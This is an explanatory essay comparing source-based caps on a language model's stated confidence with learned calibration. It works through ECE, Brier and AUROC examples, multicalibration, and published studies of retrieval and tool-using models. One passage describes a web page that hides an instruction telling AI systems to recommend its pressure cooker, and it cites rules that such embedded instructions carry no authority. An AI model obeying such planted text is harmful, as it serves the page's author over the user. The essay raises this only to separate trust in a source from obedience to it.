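# Should a language model's stated confidence be capped by the source of its evidence, or learned?

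## Stated confidence, where evidence comes from, and the two proposals

A language model's stated confidence is how sure it says it is of a claim, either as a number ("90% sure") or in words such as "probably". A person who cannot check an answer often has little else to help them decide whether to rely on it. There are two broad proposals for setting stated confidence. One caps it by rule, according to the kind of evidence behind the claim. The other trains the model, or a small program on top of it, until stated confidence matches how often the answers are right.

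Suppose a cook asks an AI assistant at what temperature water boils 3,000 metres above sea level. The answer is about 90 °C, and the assistant can reach it in four ways. It can run a program that computes boiling points from air pressure. It can search the web and find the figure in an altitude table on a cooking site. It can recall the figure from training. Or it can recall only a rule of thumb, that the boiling point falls by roughly 1 °C for every 300 metres, and subtract 10 from 100. If the cook gets the same number each time, how sure should the assistant sound in each case?

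Most people would probably let the model sound surest about the program's value and least sure about the rule of thumb. The sources in between are harder to rank, because a large model's memory may well be more reliable than a cooking site for a textbook fact like this one but would be nearly useless for yesterday's exchange rate.

### Four source classes, and where they blur

The four routes correspond to four source classes. A tool read is a value returned by a program the assistant called, such as a calculator, a database or a file reader. Retrieval covers passages that a search fetches from a document collection or the web and adds to the model's input. Parametric memory is what the model can recall from training without looking anything up, and is named after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Inference covers claims that the model derives from other claims rather than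 finding them stated anywhere. Some systems add a class for what the user has said and another for notes stored from earlier conversations. The cook's altitude, for example, might come from either.

The sources of evidence are harder to separate than their names suggest. Suppose the cooking site has one column for metres and one for feet, and the model reads the wrong one. Water boils at about 97 °C at 3,000 feet, so the assistant reports 97 °C and cites the page. The claim looks like retrieval and the page is correct, but the error comes from the model's own reading. The model can also make a mistake before a tool runs. If it passes 3,000 feet to the program instead of 3,000 metres, it gets a correct answer for the wrong altitude.

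Reasoning from a tool result causes a different difficulty. "Water boils at 90 °C here" may come from a tool, but "so the pasta will need a few minutes longer" is an inference from that value and from something the model remembers about cooking. Both can appear in the same sentence. The inference can also be less certain than its most certain premise. If a conclusion needs two premises, each right 90% of the time with independent errors, both are right only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and the reasoning itself may add further errors.

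Tools can also return text that another language model wrote. When an assistant delegates a question to a second assistant, it receives the reply through the same channel as a calculator's output, although the second assistant may have answered from memory. Any rule that depends on the source class needs some way to determine what a given sentence in the final answer is based on, which is much harder than logging the channel.

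### Measuring whether confidence is any good

An assistant is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the claims it states at 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. The table below lists ten invented answers from one assistant, with an outcome of 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

| Answer | Source class | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
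|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool read | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Tool read | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Retrieval | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Retrieval | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Parametric memory | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 6 | Parametric memory | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 7 | Parametric memory | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 8 | Inference | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 9 | Inference | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 10 | Inference | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bands of similar confidence and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. It is the average of those gaps, weighted by each band's share of the answers. The answers here fall into two bands of five. At 0.9 confidence, the assistant got four of five right, a gap of 0.1. At 0.6, it got two of five right, a gap of 0.2. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Lower is better, and zero means that average confidence equals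 accuracy in every band.

The result depends on the choice of bands. If the assistant had got four of the five 0.6 answers right, it would have been overconfident in one band and underconfident in the other, and its ECE would still be 0.15. But if all ten answers were in one wide band, average confidence would be 0.75 and accuracy 0.8, so the measured error would fall to 0.05. Small samples can also mislead. A perfectly calibrated assistant that gives five independent answers at 90% confidence will get at least one wrong about 41% of the time, so the single error among answers 1 to 5 is weak evidence of miscalibration.

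The Brier score needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, and again lower is better. The last column of the table sums to 2.25, which gives a score of 0.225. Its usefulness in training comes from a short piece of algebra. If a claim has probability *p* of being right and the assistant states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

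The second term does not depend on *q*, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*. An assistant therefore gets its best average score by stating the true probability, and does worse on average if it states a higher or lower one.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, the wrong answer does in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

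Another assistant gives the same ten answers but states a confidence of 0.6 for each. Six of the ten are right, so its ECE is exactly zero, but the cook can't use its confidence to decide which answers to doubt. All 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score reflects part of this problem. It is 0.24, slightly worse than the miscalibrated assistant's 0.225.

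Coverage is the share of questions that an assistant answers rather than declines. If the original assistant declines whenever its confidence is below 0.7, its coverage falls from 100% to 50%, and its accuracy on the questions it still answers rises from 60% to 80%. The assistant that always states 0.6 can't improve its accuracy this way, because any threshold makes it answer either every question or none.

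### The cap

A confidence cap is a rule that stated confidence may not exceed a fixed limit for the claim's source class. As a formula:

reported confidence = min(model's confidence, limit for the source).

Suppose the limits are 0.95 for a tool read, 0.85 for retrieval, 0.70 for parametric memory and 0.60 for inference. (These numbers are made up; a later section discusses a tested table.) If the model's own confidence in "90 °C" is 0.9 whatever the source, the cook sees 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 respectively. If the model is only 50% confident in the program's value, perhaps because the program also printed a warning, the cook sees 0.50. The rule never raises a number, so it can't correct an assistant that is underconfident.

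If the assistant states its confidence in words, someone also has to decide which words each limit allows. A limit of 0.70 might allow "probably" but not "certainly".

### Learned confidence

Learned confidence comes from training on cases where the right answer was known. The developer can train the model itself, rewarding it by a measure such as the Brier score, so that its stated confidence moves toward its actual rate of success. Or the developer can leave the model unchanged and use a separate calibrator to correct its output. The calibrator can be very simple. It would learn from the table that this assistant's answers were right 80% of the time when it stated 0.9 and 40% of the time when it stated 0.6. Replacing the stated numbers with those rates lowers the ECE on the ten answers from 0.15 to zero and the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.20.

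The AUROC stays at 0.71 because the corrections don't change the order of the answers. A calibrator that uses only the model's confidence can fix the scale, but it needs other information to distinguish a wrong answer from right ones that the model rated just as highly. It also needs testing on new cases, since scoring it on the same ten answers used to fit it proves very little.

### Two middle forms

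A learned calibrator can also take the source class as an input, so that 0.9 from a tool read and 0.9 from memory receive different corrections. A cap is a special case of such a calibrator that takes the lower of the stated confidence and the source's limit. The learned version can also raise confidence, and its corrections come from counted outcomes, whereas a cap's limits may come from someone's judgment. However, it needs enough data for each source. At 0.9 the table holds two tool reads, both right, and two retrievals, one of them right. A calibrator that took those counts at face value would report tool reads at 100% and retrievals at 50%, but two cases each are far too few to support those figures.

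A provenance verdict is an explicit label describing how well the sources support a claim, for instance "one undated page gives this figure and no second page confirms it". A set of rules or another trained model can examine the sources and pass this label to the answering model before it responds. The verdict doesn't cap the answering model's stated confidence, and the model still chooses its own words, but it no longer has to work out the state of the evidence from the source text alone.

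### The first argument for each side

A cap is attractive because anyone can understand what it guarantees. If a hospital caps stated confidence at 70% for claims from memory, it knows without running the model that no claim labelled as memory will reach a doctor at 95%. This holds even if the model is overconfident and estimates its own reliability poorly. However, the labels must be correct, and below the limit the stated confidence is still the model's own estimate.

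The main argument for learned confidence is that a source class discards most of the information available to the model. For example, a national weather service's page and an anonymous forum post both count as retrieval. To estimate whether a claim is right, a trained model can in principle use the date on a page, the agreement between two pages, a warning printed next to a tool's result, and the implausibility of a value. It also receives the source class as an input, so it can learn to use the class if it matters. However, nobody can inspect a trained network and read off why it reported 80%, and confidence that matches accuracy on the training cases may not match it when the questions change.

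This is part of a wider disagreement about how to govern a model's behaviour. In *Claude's Constitution*, the AI company Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith grant that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. But they object that rules don't cover every situation and lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose. They generally favour judgment, and reserve rules for cases where errors are very costly, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

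The test applies fairly well to confidence limits, though these are not their subject. Whether a cap is worth having depends largely on whether a model's judgment of its own claims is robust, which can be measured for each source. They also worry that training a model on a narrow, unexplained rule can affect its character more broadly. For example, a model taught always to recommend professional help might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person asking. That objection has some force against a cap instilled by training, but much less against one that ordinary software applies to the number after the model has produced it.

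### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers' published behaviour documents describe what the companies aim for, and both companies concede that their models fall short. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) treats calibration as part of honesty. In Askell and Carlsmith's wording, Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies, and should avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has".

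The words "or less" are awkward for a cap. If the model's confidence is 0.9 and the cap lowers the reported number to 0.7, on a literal reading the assistant has conveyed less confidence than it has. A designer could answer that the number represents the whole system's confidence rather than the model's, but readers of the reply would need to be told that. Elsewhere in the document, Askell and Carlsmith also count needless caveats and deliberately vague answers as failings, so an assistant can't avoid failing just by sounding unsure.

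Anthropic says that Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should show appropriate scepticism toward low-quality or unreliable websites. A table of caps would also favour the tool over such websites, but Anthropic distinguishes sources by their reliability, not their class. A tool shown to be faulty no longer merits that trust, and nothing in the passage suggests trusting a reliable website less because it is a website. Neither this passage nor the one on calibration sets a numerical limit on confidence, and confidence is not on the document's short list of hard constraints, which are things Claude must never do whatever the instructions. Anthropic leaves room for more detailed guidelines, names the weighting of search results of differing reliability as a possible subject, and says it may use some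 guidelines in training without publishing them widely.

OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline-level default in the February 2025 version. Guidelines are the weakest instructions in the Spec, and context can override them without an explicit instruction. The October 2025 version also named expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, such as a wrong medication dose (OpenAI, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

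The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This duty permits a numerical cap on stated confidence but does not set one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

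The new version also has a section on memories, earlier conversations and context from tools, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) calls the most interesting part for teams that build on OpenAI's models. The section mainly concerns what the user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the advice as using context to adjust a reply without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. This advice would apply to a remembered preference for metric units, but how likely a stored note is to be true is a separate question.

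### Believing a source and obeying it

Both companies are more specific about whether a model should follow instructions it finds in its inputs, and those rules are easy to mistake for rules about evidence. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI ranked instructions by authority and put tool messages and quoted text at the bottom, under "No Authority". The assistant should ignore commands there unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. That version's release notes add that relevant tool outputs may sometimes carry implicit authority, when this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. Mowshowitz finds the ranking fundamentally unchanged in the newest Spec. Anthropic similarly says that if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should not carry them out but should take into account that the email contains them.

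None of this determines how sure the assistant should be of a fact. If the cooking site's altitude table is accurate but is followed by an instruction for AI systems to recommend the site's own pressure cooker, the assistant can report the boiling point with high confidence and disregard the instruction. Conversely, it should normally follow the user's request, even though the user's belief that the hut stands at 3,000 metres may be wrong by several hundred. A confidence cap applies to the boiling point and the altitude, and doesn't affect whose instructions the assistant should follow.

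## What a cap gains and loses in theory

A cap helps an assistant that is overconfident enough and harms one that is not. The Brier score gives the exact dividing line.

### The midpoint condition

Take all the claims from one source that an assistant states at confidence *c*, and suppose that a share *a* of them are right. The earlier formula gives them an expected Brier score of (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give the general form of this split: a squared calibration gap, plus the variation in outcomes that remains among claims with the same score. A cap at some lower value *k* changes only the first part, which becomes (*k* − *a*)². The improvement is therefore

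(*c* − *a*)² − (*k* − *a*)² = (*c* − *k*)(*c* + *k* − 2*a*),

which is positive exactly when *a* is below (*c* + *k*)/2. In other words, the cap helps if the true accuracy lies nearer to the limit than to the number the assistant first gave.

Suppose an assistant states its retrieved answers with 0.95 confidence and the cap for retrieval is 0.80, making the midpoint 0.875. Half the answers come from pages that directly address the question, and 97% of those answers are right. The other half come from pages that only touch on the subject, and 60% of those answers are right. The table gives the squared gap under four ways of reporting confidence.

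| Reported confidence | Answers right 60% of the time | Answers right 97% of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for all | 0.1225 | 0.0004 | 0.0615 |
| Capped at 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.0289 | 0.0345 |
| 0.785 for all (their average accuracy) | 0.0342 | 0.0342 | 0.0342 |
| 0.60 and 0.97 respectively | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cap removes almost half of the average gap. It is very close to 0.785, the best single limit, so adjusting it would gain almost nothing. The remaining gap comes from treating the two groups alike, and only a signal that separates them can remove it. If fewer than about 26% of the answers came from the weaker pages, overall accuracy would rise above the midpoint and the cap would do more harm than good.

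*Knowledization* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a source being available and that source supporting the particular claim. A cap set by the source of the evidence misses this distinction.

Groups like these also exist within parametric memory. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) had the open model Qwen3-8B answer benchmark questions without any documents, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. For computer-security questions with estimates between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were right. But when the model's written reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the other 53 answers. The average estimate was nearly the same for both groups.

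A limit of 0.70 for memory, as in the made-up table in the first section, would make this band slightly worse overall, because 74.7% is above the midpoint of about 73%. It would help the doubtful answers but hurt the sound ones somewhat more. The samples are small, but even with larger ones the source class could not separate the two groups, because every answer came from memory.

### Calibrated and underconfident assistants

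If claims stated at *c* are right at exactly the rate *c*, then *a* is above the midpoint of *k* and *c*, and a cap adds (*c* − *k*)² to the score of each claim it lowers. Lowering a calibrated 0.95 to 0.80 adds 0.0225. As *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the Brier score decomposes into calibration and sharpness, where sharpness is roughly how far the stated confidences spread from the average. A cap worsens both the calibration and the sharpness of an assistant that was already calibrated.

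The result that a cap cannot help a calibrated assistant holds only if the assistant is calibrated within the source that the cap applies to. An assistant can be calibrated overall but not for each source. Suppose it states tool reads and remembered facts at 0.90 equally often, and that 98% of the tool reads and 82% of the remembered facts are right. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so a calibration test that pools the sources would not detect a problem. A cap of 0.80 on memory would still help, because 82% is below 85%, the midpoint between the cap and the original stated confidence. The cap would not help with the tool reads, for which the stated confidence is too low.

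Learned caution has a similar drawback. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested probes, small classifiers that estimate confidence from a model's internal activations, and found that their estimates were conservative. The probes did well on difficult benchmarks but lost some of their advantage on an easier one, where the models were already highly accurate.

### Ties and lost ranking

A cap also discards the order of the claims above the limit. Suppose an assistant gives ten retrieved answers at 0.95, nine of them right, and ten at 0.85, six of them right. The AUROC is 0.70. With a limit of 0.80, all twenty answers are stated at 0.80 and the AUROC falls to 0.50. A reader with time to check only ten can no longer use the stated confidence to pick the ten that are more likely to be wrong.

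Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, state the general rule that a strictly increasing correction, one where a higher input always gives a higher output, leaves AUROC unchanged. The rule doesn't apply to a cap, which is flat above its limit. Multiplying every retrieved answer's confidence by 0.80 would also keep confidence at or below 0.80, and it would preserve the order, with 0.95 and 0.85 becoming 0.76 and 0.68. But it would also lower a reasonable 0.50 to 0.40.

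The ties a cap creates can raise AUROC if the assistant gives its highest confidence to its worst answers. Different limits for different sources can also separate claims that were tied before. Under the made-up limits, a tool read and a remembered fact that both start at 0.90 would come out at 0.90 and 0.70, which is an improvement if the tool is more reliable. Capping loses the order within each source, but a designer could preserve it by storing the original number alongside the capped one.

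### The worst case

Caps look better under the logarithmic score than under the Brier score. The logarithmic penalty for a claim stated at confidence *q* is −ln(1 − *q*) if the claim is wrong and −ln *q* if it is right. The penalty for a wrong claim is 1.61 at 0.80 and 4.61 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. A cap at 0.80 adds much less to the penalty for a right claim, which is 0.22 at 0.80 and 0.01 at 0.99. Lowering confidence from 0.99 to 0.80 therefore improves the expected logarithmic score whenever accuracy is below about 93.4%, whereas under the Brier score accuracy must be below 89.5%.

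How much this matters depends on how much harm a confident error does in practice. The Brier penalty for a claim is never more than 1, so lowering confidence from 0.99 to 0.80 reduces the worst-case penalty only from 0.98 to 0.64. The logarithmic score fits better if an error at 0.99 is far more harmful than one at 0.80, perhaps because the reader skips a check they would otherwise have made. That seems plausible for a drug dose but not for a pub quiz.

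The bound is a good argument for having some ceiling, but a weak one for having a different ceiling for each source. A single limit of 0.95 on all claims would also bound the loss, at 3.00 per wrong claim, and would need no source labels. Even Afrin and Shihab, who study learned corrections, impose a ceiling for numerical reasons, keeping every prediction at least one millionth away from 0 and 1 when they compute the logarithmic score. Separate limits are worth the extra trouble only if confident claims from some sources are wrong more often than those from others.

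### Who sets the limits, and how precisely

Another attraction of caps is that they need little data when an assistant is badly overconfident. Under the midpoint condition, any limit between 2*a* − *c* and *c* improves the Brier score for claims stated at confidence *c* and right at rate *a*. In the retrieval example that range runs from 0.62 to 0.95, so an experienced engineer could almost certainly guess a limit inside it. If 93% of the same claims were right, the range would shrink to between 0.91 and 0.95. Measuring an accuracy of 93% to within two percentage points takes about 625 answers of known correctness. The case for guessing the limit therefore weakens as models improve.

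Learned corrections can need little data too. Afrin and Shihab studied judges, models that state a probability that another model's answer is correct, in eight domains including arithmetic, code and summarisation. Platt scaling, which adjusts confidence with two fitted numbers, did harm in 34% of cases when they fitted it in one domain and applied it in another. Temperature scaling, which stretches or shrinks confidence with one fitted number, did harm in only 9% when they fitted it on 16 labelled answers from the new domain. Twelve of the thirteen judges were small open models, so the rates may not carry over to the best current systems. But a careful person would look at almost 16 answers before choosing a cap by hand.

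Whoever sets the caps also decides how to weigh errors against lost information. A hospital that fears overconfident mistakes may cap claims from the model's memory at 0.70, although 85% of them are right. That may be sensible policy, but the capped number is no longer an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. A doctor who treats it as one will discard good answers, and can't tell a claim the model originally rated 0.70 from one it rated 0.99.

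### Unfamiliar questions and changing sources

A learned correction can fail badly when the questions change. Fedorova and colleagues tested a simple correction that replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level. They fitted it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and applied it to PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The Brier score was 0.46, worse than the 0.38 of the uncorrected confidence and far worse than the 0.15 of the same method fitted on PopQA itself. The simple correction did worse than no correction in five of the twelve transfers between their four benchmarks. The ranking of answers by confidence can also fail to transfer. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in roughly opposite orders.

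Such failures are common but not inevitable. Fedorova and colleagues' correction beat the uncorrected confidence in eleven of the twelve transfers when they added information about the model's reasoning. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.08 for a learned calibrator on languages not used to fit it, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. But a variant of the method did worse than the token probabilities when it was fitted on one set of maths problems and tested on another.

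A cap does keep the reported confidence below its limit in these conditions, but the number may still be inaccurate. No fixed limit for parametric memory suits both MMLU and PopQA, for example. Answering from memory, Qwen3-8B got 83% of the MMLU questions right and 21% of the PopQA questions. If answers stated at 0.95 were right at those overall rates, a limit of 0.70 would make stated confidence slightly less accurate on MMLU, moving it from 12 points too high to 13 points too low. On PopQA, the same limit would reduce the overstatement from 74 points to 49.

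The same problem arises when a source changes. A search engine's cap becomes too low if its results improve and too high if spam floods its index, so someone must notice the change and revise the cap. Afrin and Shihab prove that without further assumptions, no method that has labelled answers only from the old conditions can guarantee calibration in the new ones. For some pairs of situations that look identical without labels, every such method has a calibration error of at least 0.25 in one of the two. This result applies to both caps and trained calibrators.

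A change in a source's accuracy is only a rough sign that a confidence correction will no longer work. In *Shared Doubt* (2026), calibration transferred better between languages in which the model's accuracy was similar. But Afrin and Shihab found a correlation of only 0.25 between the change in accuracy and how badly a correction transferred, with a confidence interval that included zero. When a second model wrote the answers, the correlation was 0.09. They also construct two cases with the same change in accuracy, where the same correction has an error of zero in one case and 0.5 in the other.

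### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration can use source classes without fixed limits. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to prevent a kind of unfairness. A bank could assign every member of a disadvantaged group the same predicted chance of repaying a loan, equal to the group's average. Its predictions for the group would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would turn away members who were well able to repay. Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, at each level of predicted probability. The groups may overlap, so the collection can include the reliable borrowers inside the disadvantaged group, if they can be identified from the data.

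For an assistant, the groups could be the source classes together with finer properties, such as whether a second page agrees. A typical algorithm works as follows:

1. For every group and confidence level, compare stated confidence with accuracy on labelled answers.
2. Find the combination with the largest gap, weighted by how many answers it contains.
3. Shift the confidence of those answers to match their accuracy.
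4. Repeat until every remaining gap is within a chosen tolerance.

If source classes were the only groups, confidence in the table's retrieved answers would move from 0.95 to 0.785. If the groups also separated pages that address the question from those that only touch on it, confidence would move to 0.97 for the first group and 0.60 for the second. Multicalibration sacrifices almost no accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor's squared error can exceed that of the best predictor in any chosen comparison set by no more than a small multiple of the tolerance.

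Fedorova and colleagues measured the benefit of finer groups. On MMLU the uncorrected Brier score was 0.233. One correction for all answers brought it to 0.137, corrections by topic to 0.127, and corrections by topic and by properties of the written reasoning to 0.112. None of these groups was a source class, so the experiment supports the method in general but does not show how much source labels would add.

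Learning multicalibrated confidence requires labelled data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that if the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks, the number of examples needed grows roughly as the inverse cube of that error, so halving the error takes about eight times the data. For a small fixed set of groups, such as four source classes, halving it takes about four times the data. But the method that needs only this much data reports for each example the average accuracy of all examples in the same groups, so with source classes it would give every retrieved claim the same confidence.

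Sorting answers by both source and the assistant's own confidence, with four sources and ten confidence bands, makes 40 cells. Estimating an accuracy near 80% to within five points takes about 250 labelled answers per cell, or 10,000 in total, and rare combinations would fill slowly. Detommaso and colleagues found that multicalibration algorithms tend to overfit because some cells have very few examples. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran such algorithms more than 45,000 times on tables, images and text. The algorithms worked best with plenty of data, and standard corrections such as Platt scaling sometimes did nearly as well. Models that were calibrated overall also tended to be calibrated within groups. However, most of those groups were demographic, and sources of evidence may differ more in reliability. With a few hundred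 labelled answers, a separate one-number correction for each source is probably the better choice.

### Confidence along a chain of inference

A fixed limit suits inference less than any other class of evidence, because a conclusion's reliability depends on how many steps led to it. If an argument needs five steps, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, all five are right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. With ten steps the figure is 0.60, and with twenty it is 0.36. A limit of 0.60 for all inferences would be about right for ten such steps, far too low for one and much too high for twenty.

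One simple rule for combining the steps is to multiply their probabilities, which assumes either that errors are independent or that each 0.95 already means "right, given that the earlier steps were right". Another is to give the conclusion the confidence of its weakest step, which here is 0.95 however long the chain. This is exact only if all the other steps are right whenever the weakest one is. That could nearly happen if all five steps relied on the same table and the table were the only thing likely to be wrong.

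The probability that all five steps are right lies between 0.75 and 0.95, however the errors are related. The lower figure is 1 minus the sum of the five error rates, and the upper figure is the probability that the weakest step is right. The weakest step therefore sets a ceiling on the chance that the whole argument is sound, but it is a poor estimate of that chance when many steps are equally doubtful. If one step is at 0.60 and the other four are at 0.99, the product is 0.58, close to the weakest step's 0.60.

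Both rules estimate whether the argument is sound, but a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is unsound. The cook who infers that pasta takes longer at 3,000 metres will be right even if water boils there at 88 °C rather than 90 °C. A second argument may also support the conclusion, though agreement between sources counts for much less if one copied the other.

Capping the confidence in each premise and then multiplying can make the confidence in the conclusion far too low. If five retrieved premises are each right 95% of the time and a cap lowers each to 0.80, multiplying gives 0.33 for a conclusion whose premises are all right 77% of the time. The weakest-step rule gives 0.80, which is close only because the cap happens to lower the estimate by about as much as the rule inflates it. A designer who wants both a cap and multiplication should multiply the uncapped probabilities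 and then cap only the conclusion.

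## Measurements of confidence and accuracy by type of source

Separate confidence caps for each type of source make sense only if the differences in reliability between types hold across different sets of questions. Experiments find average differences, but the ranking of the types changes with the questions and the model, and reliability also varies widely within each type.

### Search and code in a small model

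In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues compare two kinds of tool. Evidence tools, such as web search, supply retrieval, which is text that may not answer the question. Verification tools, such as a code interpreter, supply tool reads, which are the exact results of running a program.

The pilot study used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The model answered each question from memory, then after being told in the prompt that it could call a tool, and then after reinforcement learning (training by reward) had taught it to use the tool. The search questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two sets of factual questions. The code questions were maths problems from MATH-500 and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult school competition.

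Xuan and colleagues took the questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups and averaged its stated confidence on them in each set-up. Lower is better because all these answers are wrong. The questions are the same in each set-up, so differences in accuracy don't affect the comparison. Each cell below gives accuracy on all questions, then average confidence on the shared errors.

| Questions and tool | From memory | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
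|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5% / 0.879 | 34.3% / 0.901 | 43.1% / 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7% / 0.859 | 22.4% / 0.911 | 27.4% / 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2% / 0.968 | 4.4% / 0.915 | 18.2% / 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, code | 15.7% / 0.968 | 5.8% / 0.904 | 19.8% / 0.879 |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4% / 0.971 | 48.6% / 0.913 | 77.0% / 0.890 |

Search made the model more accurate overall but raised its confidence in the answers it still got wrong. Using code lowered its confidence in wrong answers, even where prompting it to write programs reduced its accuracy. Both the increase with search and the decrease with code were statistically significant when trained tool use was compared with answering from memory.

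Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the tools fail. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which signals to the model that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns some text, and the model may treat shared words as support, or treat the search itself as a reason for confidence. This explanation is plausible, but the pilot study did not test it. One test would be to hide the error messages from the model, or to have the search tool report when it finds nothing useful.

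The study also used search only for factual questions and code only for maths, so some of the contrast between the tools may come from the questions. Although code lowered confidence on errors, the trained model still stated 0.87 to 0.89 on them, which would give a reader very little warning. A limit of 0.95 for tool reads would not change the stated confidence of a typical wrong answer.

### Surer of errors, but better calibrated

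Calibration depends on how many errors a model makes as well as how confident it is in them. Answering from memory, the model got 15.5% of Natural Questions right. If its average confidence over all answers was close to the 0.879 it stated on the shared errors, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 0.72. The trained search agent had an ECE of 0.528. It was more confident in its wrong answers but gave far fewer of them, so it was probably better calibrated. On HotpotQA, where search helped less, the same rough estimate gives a gap of 0.67 for answers from memory, and the trained search agent's ECE was 0.699.

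Liu, Wang and colleagues (*NAACL*, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with and without retrieval on Natural Questions, HotpotQA, Bamboogle and StrategyQA. The models' average ECE was between 0.54 and 0.68 without retrieval, and between 0.42 and 0.55 with passages from Wikipedia and the same kind of plain prompt. It fell for every model with both of the search methods they tried, and AUROC rose in seven of the eight comparisons. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, however, three of the four models became slightly worse calibrated with retrieval.

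Retrieval therefore needs the lower cap if we go by confidence on errors, but memory needs it if we go by the gap between confidence and accuracy. Under the midpoint condition, whether a cap helps depends on the gap, so for small models on factual questions the case for a strict cap is stronger for memory. Confidence on errors matters more if the main danger is that a reader skips a check because the assistant sounded certain.

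Retrieval improved calibration but left it poor. Because the average ECE was above 0.4, almost any cap below the models' usual confidence would have improved their Brier scores on these benchmarks.

### What the retrieved passages contain

Liu and colleagues studied what makes confidence unreliable after a search by controlling the passages given to the model. They paired each question with a passage containing the correct answer and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write other passages that were misleading or useless. Contradictory passages supported a wrong answer. Related passages shared a person, a relation or a theme with the question but did not contain enough to answer it. Irrelevant passages were about something else. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with ranges where the position of the correct passage varied between first, second and third.

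| Passages in the model's input | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| Correct, plus two related | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 |
| Correct, plus two irrelevant | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 |
| Correct, plus two contradictory | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 |
| Three related | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| Three irrelevant | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| Three contradictory | 0.777 | 0.416 |

All seven rows count as retrieval, but the worst ECE is about eight times the best. With only the correct passage, the model was fairly well calibrated, and a strict cap would have done harm. With three passages supporting wrong answers, the model's confidence was almost useless and tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

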